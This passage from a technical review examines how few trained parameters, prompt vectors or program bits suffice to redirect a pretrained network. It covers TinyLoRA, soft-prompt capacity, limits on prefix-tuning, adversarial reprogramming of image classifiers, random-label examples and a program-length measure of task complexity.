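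The result was about 2 bits per parameter across networks of many sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing each weight in 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with a later estimate of about 3.6 bits, so the order of magnitude seems fairly reliable for whole networks.

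If adapters also store 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with its 2.6 million parameters, can hold about 5.2 million bits, or some 110,000 of the invented biographies. That capacity is 16 times the information the MATH run could supply. At 1 bit per parameter it would still be 8 times as much, so the conclusion that rank 1 is enough for this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

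Supervised training can use up an adapter's capacity. Baseten (2025) fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes and found that ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. Each example had about 1,000 tokens of output, so at one bit per token the dataset contained about 30 million bits. In a network shaped like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, rank 4 would hold about 21 million bits and rank 8 about 42 million, which is consistent with rank 4 falling behind and rank 8 keeping up. But by the same calculation rank 1 would be full after roughly 5,000 examples, much earlier than Baseten saw it fall behind. One bit per token may be too high an estimate, because a clinical note is largely predictable from the conversation it records.

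Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate also comes from training whole networks for a very long time, whereas fine-tuning seldom repeats a fact a thousand times. Li and colleagues' random-label experiment implied less than one bit per parameter. The estimate can show that an adapter is more than large enough, but it is too rough to find the smallest one that would work.

### An adapter with thirteen numbers

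Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for that smallest adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from a standard way of taking a matrix apart, the singular value decomposition. It writes W as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength, and the r strongest patterns give an approximation UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V describe the patterns and Σ contains their strengths. TinyLoRA freezes all of these and changes the matrix as follows:

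W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to v_u, which set how strongly each random mixture of W's own patterns is added to W. This resembles random-subspace training, except that the random directions come from the strongest patterns in the network. Morris and colleagues set r to 2 because keeping more patterns made the results worse.

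Even with u = 1, a separate number for every matrix adds up. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers of seven matrices, which makes 560. TinyLoRA therefore lets several matrices share the same numbers. If n is the number of layers, m the matrices per layer and s the matrices in each sharing group, then

trained parameters = n × m × u / s

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in all. If each group of 16 matrices shares one parameter, the adapter has 13 parameters, with the last group containing only four matrices. If all 196 matrices share one parameter, the adapter has just one.

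Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of this model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, using reinforcement learning with four attempts per problem and three passes over the data. They tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and averaged each result over three runs. The model reached 91% accuracy with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about as many as a text prompt of twelve tokens.

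The run made about 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter would need 45,000 parameters to store them all, but 13 were enough for most of the improvement. Choosing an adapter's size by this capacity argument is safe, but the result can be thousands of times larger than the task requires.

Training a single number raised the score by 4 points, even though it could only change how far the network moved along one random direction. This suggests, as the intrinsic-dimension experiments did, that useful changes lie in many directions from the starting weights.

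### The starting score

The paper gives two starting scores on GSM8K for the same model, and the gain from training 13 parameters depends on which is used. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. The results table gives 88.2%, rising to 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points. The Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a newsletter review, reports a rise from roughly 88% to 91%.

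The table's caption credits the scores before training and after full fine-tuning to Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports exactly these figures on all six benchmarks, but it lists them under the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Morris and colleagues list them under the instruction-tuned version. Either Morris and colleagues trained the base model and mislabelled it, or they trained the instruction-tuned model and compared it with the base model's scores.

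The 76% probably comes from the paper's own test of the untrained model in the GSM8K experiment. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached 83% there, and the paper describes such small supervised updates as barely better than no training. If the model had started at 88.2%, the supervised training would have made it worse. The 76% could also be a copying error, because it equals the table's starting score for the 3-billion-parameter model. A gain of 15 points is likelier for the GSM8K run, but it remains unconfirmed.

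### Larger models and other families

Morris and colleagues report that larger Qwen2.5 models need fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned score. As a rough check, the next table converts the averages over six mathematics benchmarks into the gap recovered, for models trained on the harder problems.

| Parameters per matrix | 3B: number trained | 3B: gap recovered | 7B: number trained | 7B: gap recovered | 7B specialised in mathematics: gap recovered |
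|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 16 | 29% | 13 | 66% | not tested |
| 1/4 | 63 | 47% | 49 | 62% | not tested |
| 1 | 252 | 80% | 196 | 87% | 29% |
| 2 | 504 | 88% | 392 | 95% | 70% |
| 32 | 8,064 | 82% | 6,272 | 91% | 70% |
| 512 | 129,024 | 93% | 100,352 | 96% | 80% |

The larger model recovers more of its gap in every row, and more than twice as much with the smallest adapters. It also uses fewer parameters at the same setting, because TinyLoRA's parameter count depends on depth but not width, and the larger model has 28 layers while the smaller one has 36.

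The comparison is weakened by noisy scores, since one of the six benchmarks has only 30 problems, and one extra solution there moves the average by about 4% of the gap. A more serious problem is the doubt about the 7-billion-parameter model's starting score. If that model started at an average of 46% instead of 40.3%, with the same final score, 13 parameters recovered 45% of the gap instead of 66%. The 3-billion-parameter model would still be behind, but by much less. Zeng and colleagues did not test a model of that size, so its reference scores must come from somewhere else and may not be comparable.

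The last column also shows that adapters of the same size can recover very different shares of the gap. An adapter with 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gap in the general model, but only 29% in a Qwen2.5 model of the same size and shape specialised in mathematics. The specialised model had a wider gap to close, 22 points against 15, partly because it started at only 65.5% on GSM8K.

Differences between model families are larger still. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama for the same score. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and a Llama of similar size reached 60%. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama hardly improved. The team doesn't know whether the cause is the architecture or the pre-training, which some researchers suspect included the test problems.

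Zeng and colleagues' work on full fine-tuning suggests a more ordinary reason. The base Qwen2.5-7B already checked its work and set intermediate goals before any reinforcement learning, and training changed these behaviors little. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K during training, and it came to verify answers and list cases three to four times as often. If Llama has more to change, it makes sense that it needs a bigger adapter. A count like 13 therefore depends on the particular network as well as the task, so it is not a measure of school mathematics alone.

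Morris and colleagues expect that trillion-parameter models may be trainable for many tasks with only a handful of parameters. They acknowledge that all their evidence comes from mathematics. Most of it also comes from one family of models, the one that responds best.

### Why demonstrations need bigger adapters

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning at these sizes. With 120 parameters, it reached 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning, and it worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to reach the same performance.

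One suggested reason that reinforcement learning can work with a smaller adapter than supervised training is that demonstrations contain irrelevant detail. A worked solution contains the right method, but also its author's wording, layout and choice of steps. Supervised training penalises the model for every token it fails to predict, so a small adapter may use up its capacity on style. In reinforcement learning, features of an attempt that are unrelated to success occur equally often with high and low rewards, so their effects cancel out over many attempts.

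The explanation fits the results, but the experiment changed two things at once: the demonstrations gave more feedback per token, and the model had not written them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, came closer to separating the two. They trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own attempts and a stronger, already trained copy gives feedback on every token. On mathematics, this gave training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning in the same number of steps.

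Detailed feedback is therefore not in itself too much for a small adapter to learn from. Ordinary demonstrations may work poorly because they require the model to imitate unfamiliar text. Zhu and colleagues' adapters were probably larger than 13 parameters, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is evidence against a general rule that only reinforcement learning works with tiny updates.

### Training large, storing small

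The smallest adapter that can be trained directly may be larger than the smallest one that would work, because training inside a small adapter may fail to find a short update even if one exists. Similarly, a six-digit safe code takes 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it might need a million tries to find it.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, show that the search method matters even with one to four parameters. They trained the same TinyLoRA adapters in two ways on ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The usual method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the parameters in small steps. Bayesian optimisation tries complete sets of parameter values, builds a statistical model of how the score depends on them, and uses that model to choose which values to try next. Bayesian optimisation matched or beat reinforcement learning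 in most comparisons. With two parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 4.9 points higher on GSM8K.

When Kulkarni and colleagues trained for the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, the new method took about 2,000 attempts, on average over the larger models, to overtake the final result that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000. A tiny adapter can therefore score low because the search failed.

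Zhu and colleagues had a mathematical reason to want small updates. They wanted to guarantee, from results on the training problems, how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind. Leaving out a small correction for testing on a sample, their guarantee has this form:

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − penalty

penalty = (1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

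C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts scored on each, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 500,000 problems, 64 attempts each and δ = 0.05, an update of 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, gives a penalty of about 10 percentage points. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) puts the usable update size at a few kilobytes, over 500 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter for its model. Since the penalty grows with the square root of C, an update 500 times larger would raise the penalty above 200 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

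The formula does not depend on how the update was found, so Zhu and colleagues trained far more parameters than they meant to keep. They first used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. They then distilled the result into a TinyLoRA adapter and rounded each of its numbers to one of five levels, which takes 2.3 bits per number.

The finished updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the rank-64 adapters and kept 84 to 97% of their accuracy, across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. When Zhu and colleagues trained TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning, without the large adapter, the guaranteed accuracy was about 15% lower.

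Like the d90 threshold, the "84% of the accuracy" figure includes accuracy the model already had before training. But the guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured accuracies, so the compressed updates preserved substantial gains.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a less extreme case of compression after training. For four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a rank-32 adapter on the attention matrices, trained on only 100 problems, matched the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. Although the rank was the same, the adapters made up between 0.27 and 0.49% of the parameters, depending on the model.

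Numerical precision also matters more for finding an update than for storing it. During training, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit numbers than from 16-bit ones, even when both adapters were the same size in bytes. The extra precision seems to help training take small steps. Zhu and colleagues' finished adapters lost only a little accuracy when stored at 2.3 bits per number.

The two teams draw nearly opposite conclusions from very small updates. Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already has the knowledge and that training changes only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Zhu and colleagues write that their training gives the model "new capabilities that generalize beyond the training data". The size of the update can't settle the disagreement because a small update, like a low intrinsic dimension, rules out a large body of new facts but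 not a compact new procedure. Training could have found such a procedure for the rank-64 adapter over many attempts.

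## Prompt length: redirecting a network through its input alone

Although a prompt changes none of a network's weights, the network's response doesn't always show what it could already do. Whether it does depends on how much information the prompt holds, which the prompt's length in tokens doesn't measure.

### A frame around the picture

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, redirected six image classifiers by changing only their input images. The classifiers had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each new task, the researchers put a small picture, such as a handwritten digit, in the centre of a larger image and filled the frame around it with a coloured pattern. They fixed in advance which ImageNet categories would stand for which answers, so that in a square-counting task "ostrich" meant ten squares.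 They then adjusted the pattern with gradient steps, keeping the network frozen. For each network and task, they used the same pattern around every picture.

All the tasks have ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10%.

| Task | Network | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Counting white squares | Six trained classifiers | 97.6–99.99% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Six trained classifiers | 95.0–97.5% |
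| Digits with the pixels shuffled | Six trained classifiers | 96.8–97.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Six trained classifiers | 58.6–69.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Five of the same designs, untrained | 10.3–45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | The sixth design (ResNet V2 50), untrained | 93.3% |

The method works only because the networks are nonlinear. In a linear model, the output is one weighted sum over the picture plus another over the frame. The frame's sum is the same for every picture, so the frame could shift the output towards one answer but could not change how the model processes the digits.

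This is hard to call elicitation of an existing skill. Shuffled digits look like nothing in ImageNet, yet the classifiers handled them as well as ordinary digits, and Elsayed and colleagues conclude that similarity between the old and new data doesn't explain the result. The frame also had plenty of room for new information, with about 266,000 adjustable values, some 350 times as many as Li and colleagues needed to teach an untrained network to recognize digits.

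Reprogramming failed on five of the six untrained networks, so training on ImageNet clearly helped, though the one success shows that it isn't strictly necessary. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that random weights may be badly scaled, but they could not tell whether the five failures had no suitable frame or whether their search missed it. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) quotes a later finding that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. The same seems to hold for language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a trained prefix on a GPT-2 language model with random weights scored barely better than always giving the most common answer.

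### Shorter soft prompts for larger models

In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors for five sizes of T5, a family of language models from Google. They tested the prompts on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Prompts of 100 vectors matched full fine-tuning on the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, but fell short of it on the smaller models.

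Larger models also needed fewer vectors. Most sizes did much better with 20 vectors than with one, but gained little beyond 20. The largest model did well with just one, which Lester and colleagues take as a sign that a larger model needs "less conditioning signal". *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of fine-tuning methods, uses their results to estimate the prompt length at which each model's performance levels off. The last column below shows that length multiplied by the model's width.

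| Model | Numbers per vector | Vectors at which the score levels off | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 1,024 | 20 | 20,480 |
| T5-XL | 2,048 | 5 | 10,240 |
| T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 4,096 | 5 or fewer | 20,480 or fewer |

The prompt has a quarter as many vectors for T5-XXL as for T5-Large, but each vector is four times as long, so the count of trained numbers may not fall at all. The exact length at which the curves flatten is unknown because only five lengths were tested. The single-vector result for the largest model, with 4,096 trained numbers, is better evidence of a real decrease.

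The length needed also depends on the task. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) tested a related method that adds trained vectors at every layer of the network. Scores rose with length up to 200 for summarising articles but only up to 10 for turning tables into sentences, then dropped slightly on both tasks.

A prompt can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. T5 was originally pre-trained to fill gaps in text, with special markers around each gap. When Lester and colleagues used these models unchanged, on many tasks the mid-sized ones never learned to give a permitted answer and scored zero. Continuing the pre-training on ordinary text for a tenth as many steps made prompts work at every size, though the largest model did well even without this. A comparison of prompt lengths may therefore partly measure how close each model's usual output is to the required format.

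### What a prompt is worth in examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured the value of a prompt in labelled examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large in two ways. The ordinary method adds a new output layer that picks one of the possible answers. The other puts the input into a written prompt with a blank and trains the model to fill it. For example, the prompt might be a passage followed by "Based on the previous passage", a question and a blank to fill with "yes" or "no". They ran each method four times at each dataset size, from 10 examples up to the full dataset.

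This gives two effort curves per task. If the ordinary method needs 900 examples to reach 70% and the prompted method needs 400, the prompt is worth 500 examples at that target. Le Scao and Rush averaged this distance over all the accuracies that both methods reached:

average advantage = area between the two curves / height of the shared accuracy range

As a control, they kept the prompt's sentence but replaced the answer words with random first names that had no connection to the answers' meaning. The model might have to write "Mary" for "yes", for example.

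| Task | Worth of the prompt, in examples | Worth with names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| Is the writer committed to a claim? (CB) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? (WiC) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

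The prompt was also worth roughly 280 to 380 examples on the three remaining tasks, with wide margins of error. On WiC it lowered performance. The wording mattered little, since results usually varied less between different prompts for a task than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

On MNLI, where the prompt's advantage built up over thousands of examples, the model had enough data to learn what the names stood for, and the prompt kept nearly all of its advantage. On CB, which has only 250 examples, nearly all of the advantage depended on meaningful answers. A prompt therefore gives the model at least a way of reading the input and a set of answers it already understands, and enough examples can replace the set of answers.

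These figures are averages over a range of targets, so they may not hold at any particular one. Le Scao and Rush note that weighting the highest accuracies more heavily would raise the prompt's worth on MNLI and CB but lower it on BoolQ. Part of the advantage may also arise because the ordinary method has to train its new output layer from scratch. The table covers only one model, with 355 million parameters, so it doesn't show how the exchange rate changes with size.

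### How much fits into one vector

The two kinds of prompt differ greatly in how much each position can hold. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model, put one trainable vector before a text, and adjusted the vector to make the model predict the text. They counted a text length as successful if the model got at least 99% of the tokens right, given the correct tokens before each one.

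| Model | Tokens of a book held by one vector | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The random words matter because a language model can predict much of a book without the vector. Kuratov and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the result was about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, so the capacity depends little on the kind of text. A token of ordinary text specifies at most 17 bits, so one soft vector can carry nearly 300 times as much information.

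The vector still used only about 7% of its 65,536 bits of storage (4,096 numbers of 16 bits each). That is roughly 1.2 bits per trained number, in the same range as Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for the weights of a whole network. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, but more slowly in Llama-3.2-1B, where 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens. If it grew in proportion for the larger Llama, a soft prompt of twenty vectors would hold about 97,000 bits in 1.3 million bits of storage. A text prompt of 200 tokens holds at most 3,400 bits.

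A soft vector isn't a fixed unit, even among models of similar size. Models with about a billion parameters held between 128 and 512 tokens per vector, while the larger Pythia-2.8B held 128. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pre-training lets a model use more of a vector's capacity. Reproducing a text is a special task, and they don't show that a vector can hold as many bits of useful instruction. Still, a "single-token prompt" for a large model may contain as much information as several pages of writing.

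### The search behind a short prompt

Prompt length also doesn't measure the work of finding the prompt. Lester and colleagues trained each soft prompt for up to 30,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 960,000 examples in total, counting repeats. For CB, that is nearly 4,000 passes through 250 examples, although they kept the version that performed best during training. Training the frames that turned ImageNet classifiers into digit classifiers took 60,000 steps with 400 images per step. Kuratov and colleagues had to optimise a new vector for every text.

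A person may write an adequate text prompt in a minute, or may try hundreds of wordings and publish only the best, so two prompts of equal length can represent very different amounts of work. This search matters when judging who could redirect a model, because it may be most of the effort.

### Why a prefix can't redirect attention

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefixes, the trained vectors that prefix-tuning adds at every layer, to look for limits on what any prompt can do. Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to both kinds of prompt.

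The argument turns on attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. At each position i, the network computes a score s_ij for every position j and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

The output at position i is the average of what the other positions offer, weighted by these shares. A prefix vector at position 0 adds one term to the sum below the line and leaves everything above it unchanged. The new shares are

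A′_ij = A_ij × (1 − A′_i0)

Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half of the total. The shares become 30% and 15%, and the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Full fine-tuning could reverse that order by changing the scores. With t_i for the old output and c for what the prefix vector offers, the new output is

t′_i = A′_i0 × c + (1 − A′_i0) × t_i

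The prefix pulls the output towards the same vector c whatever the input, and the input affects only how strongly.

Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer network to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on the new task, but a prefix reached 0% because the network still attended to the smallest digits first.

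Another network had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could make it do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper network that had learned the same tasks, a ten-vector prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a combination the network had not been trained on, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. But a ten-vector prefix reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, which requires finding and counting matches.

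On that last task, a small adapter (a rank-1 LoRA) reached 92% in a four-layer network, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%. Since the two were the same size, the difference must come from where in the network they act. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a task takes much effort when measured in other units.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit by way of probability theory. If a network has learned a mixture of tasks, its prediction can be written as

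P(answer | prompt, input) = Σ_tasks P(task | prompt, input) × P(answer | task, input)

A prompt changes the first factor, the probability of each task. A task absent from the mixture has zero probability under any prompt, and only a change to the network's weights can add it. The network with four tasks behaves this way, starting near 25% for each task and moving to over 90% for one.

The attention argument is exact only within a single layer, because the pull towards c changes the next layer's input and so can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues show that this effect is more restricted than what fine-tuning can do, but for deep networks they have only experimental evidence from toy models, not a proof. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes, especially long ones, considerably altered attention in large language models yet still performed badly. It concludes that fixed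 attention isn't the cause. The two results may be compatible, since a prefix takes attention away from the input in its own layer and can change how attention is distributed in later layers.

### Prompts that contain the whole task

Four months later, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function, which sounds like the opposite of the earlier result. For functions of whole sequences, their proof requires a network whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence length.

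The reason lies in the number of prefix vectors. One vector pulls every output in one direction. With thousands of them, each input can attend to different ones and get a different result, so the prefix can act as a lookup table. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, build such a table explicitly. They choose sample inputs x_k with known answers y_k and construct a soft prompt that makes the attention layer compute, approximately,

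f(x) ≈ Σ_k y_k × exp(−|x − x_k|² / 2h²) / Σ_k exp(−|x − x_k|² / 2h²)

This is a classical statistical estimate, an average of the known answers that gives most weight to the samples closest to x. The width h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from x. Attention is well suited to computing this average because it already divides exponentials by their sum.

Hsu and Lai's network has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights, so all the information about the task comes from the prompt. Success with a sufficiently long soft prompt is therefore not evidence that a network already had the capability.

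The limits and the universality results rest on different assumptions:

- **The weights.** *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite network can compute any computable function if given the right text prompt, but this is a specially designed network. Universality can't hold for every network, since one with a layer that erases its input will ignore all prompts. A trained language model lies somewhere in between.
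- **The length and size of the prompt.** The approximation results let the prompt grow as the required precision increases. A table with ten sample points along each of ten input variables already needs ten billion entries. Hsu and Lai's construction does better if the inputs vary in only a few ways, and it can trade length against larger numbers in the vectors or a wider network.
- **The search.** A proof that a prompt exists doesn't mean gradient steps will find it. Petrov and colleagues observed in 2023 that trained prefixes made little use of their extra vectors, because attention was divided among them in nearly the same way whatever the input.

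In practice, the limits probably describe short prompts for ordinary models better than the universality results do, but the universality results are a reason not to read much into long soft prompts. A twenty-word instruction holds a few hundred bits at most, so if it makes a model do something complicated, the model must already have had nearly all of the ability, at least as separate skills that the prompt combined.

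### Examples with random labels

Solved examples are a common kind of text prompt. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested what a model takes from them by making the solutions useless. They asked base versions of Llama 3.1 to judge answers as true or false. Each prompt included a few earlier cases, and they labeled a random half of these "True" and the rest "False".

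On three datasets, such prompts recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between having no examples and having many examples with correct labels. These percentages aren't comparable with those measured against full fine-tuning, because the upper end of the gap is the best prompted score. For judging which of two replies to a user is better, one example with a random label scored within a point of correctly labelled examples. For checking solutions to the GSM8K mathematics problems, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, and adding more didn't help. With correct labels, accuracy kept rising to 68% at 16 examples.

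Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned that from them. This rules out the main alternative to elicitation, which makes it stronger evidence than a low number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues think the examples make the task and the answer format more salient. In the mathematics task, about 10 points came from seeing what the task looked like and a further 7 from correct labels.

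Part of the gain may reflect a poor starting score. Without examples, the model was right about half the time on the mathematics task, no better than guessing. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, it already scored about 75% without examples, and random labels made it clearly worse. Small details of the prompt also affected the results. An earlier team's prompts had ended in a stray space, after which Llama tends to write a number instead of a word. Deleting the space improved accuracy, especially with random examples.

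Shrivastava and colleagues then recovered 83 to 100% of the gap without correct labels. They used the model's own answers as the labels in the next prompt, repeated this, and corrected answers that contradicted each other. On one dataset, though, the check for contradictions leaked some information about the true labels.

The advantage of correct labels grew with the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, correct labels added roughly 10 points, while the model's own labels mostly added nothing. They infer that the larger runs taught the model something new, but that many correct labels might also have made an existing skill more reliable.

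## Program length in bits: one scale for data, adapters and prompts

A thousand examples, a rank-1 adapter and a twenty-word instruction share no unit, so it is hard to tell which is the smallest intervention. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale by turning each into a computer program and counting the program's bits. They wanted to settle the dispute that began with LIMA, in which some people counted examples, others parameters and others prompts.

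### Task complexity

The measure builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string of one million ones, which takes only a few words to describe. Most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fit machine learning directly, because a task has many possible inputs and a solution can be partly right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore define a task T by its possible inputs, its possible outputs, the probability of each input and a rule S that scores each answer. A program P has a score on the task:

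score(P) = average of S(x, P(x)) over the inputs x

The task complexity at target performance d is then

C(T, d) = length of the shortest program P with score(P) ≥ d

In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) had proposed nearly the same measure for comparing tests given to animals, people and machines. His measure also depends on a target.

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would have to read English, plan and calculate, so it is presumably very long. It can be much shorter if it has access to the weights θ of a language model that does most of this already. The conditional task complexity, C(T, d | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with that access. The difference is the information the model holds about the task:

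I(T, d; θ) = C(T, d) − C(T, d | θ)

A program can always ignore the weights, so access to them never makes the shortest program longer. I is therefore never negative. It is also at most the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus a small constant, because a program without access can include its own copy of the weights.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks have high complexity without the pre-trained model and low complexity with it.

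### From examples, adapters and prompts to programs

Each program is a Python script plus a file of stored data. If the file contains text, the model itself compresses it by arithmetic coding, which gives short codes to tokens the model expects. A token to which the model gives probability q takes

−log₂ q bits

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10.

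A data program stores training examples in compressed form. When it runs, it decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on them, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. The examples take fewer bits as the model gets better at predicting them. The study's largest dataset has 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions and compresses to about 30 million bits with a 3-billion-parameter model, or 76 bits per problem, which is less than five uncompressed tokens would take.

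A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every question. An adapter program stores the trained numbers, at 16 bits each for ordinary LoRA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used Bayesian-LoRA, in which training also determines the rank of each matrix and how many bits to keep per number.

The count excludes the model and its tokenizer, all software libraries, and the search that found the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues admit that someone could abuse the library exclusion by moving a whole program into a library, but say they did not. In theory, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes every length by at most a fixed constant.

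For short programs, though, such a constant is large relative to the program's length. The script for running a prompt program takes 3,704 bits before it contains any prompt. A script that puts the questions to the model without adapting it still takes 2,952 bits, most of which a library with a ready-made prompting function would remove.

### What a few thousand bits achieve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. They used GSM8K for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions and FLORES-200 for translation from English to French. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation. For each method they varied settings such as the number of training examples (from 8 to 32,768, and the full dataset). They then discarded every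 program for which another was both shorter and higher-scoring, and the remaining programs form an effort curve in bits.

| Pre-trained model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Mathematics | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Mathematics | 5 million | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 | Mathematics | 50 billion | 58.4% (its best) |
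| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | Instructions | 25 million | 68.5% (its best) |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. The 1.2-million-bit program takes up 151 kilobytes, about the size of one ImageNet photograph, while Olmo3-7B's pre-training text takes up about 24 terabytes.

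The shortest programs on the curves mostly used prompts. If the 4,358-bit program also used one, its prompt takes 654 bits and the script takes the rest. For translation, the prompt would take 288 bits. Prompts this short can hold a few solved examples if the model assigns them high probability, but they are too short to teach arithmetic or French. As in the experiments with random labels, part of the gain may come from showing a base model what kind of answer to give.

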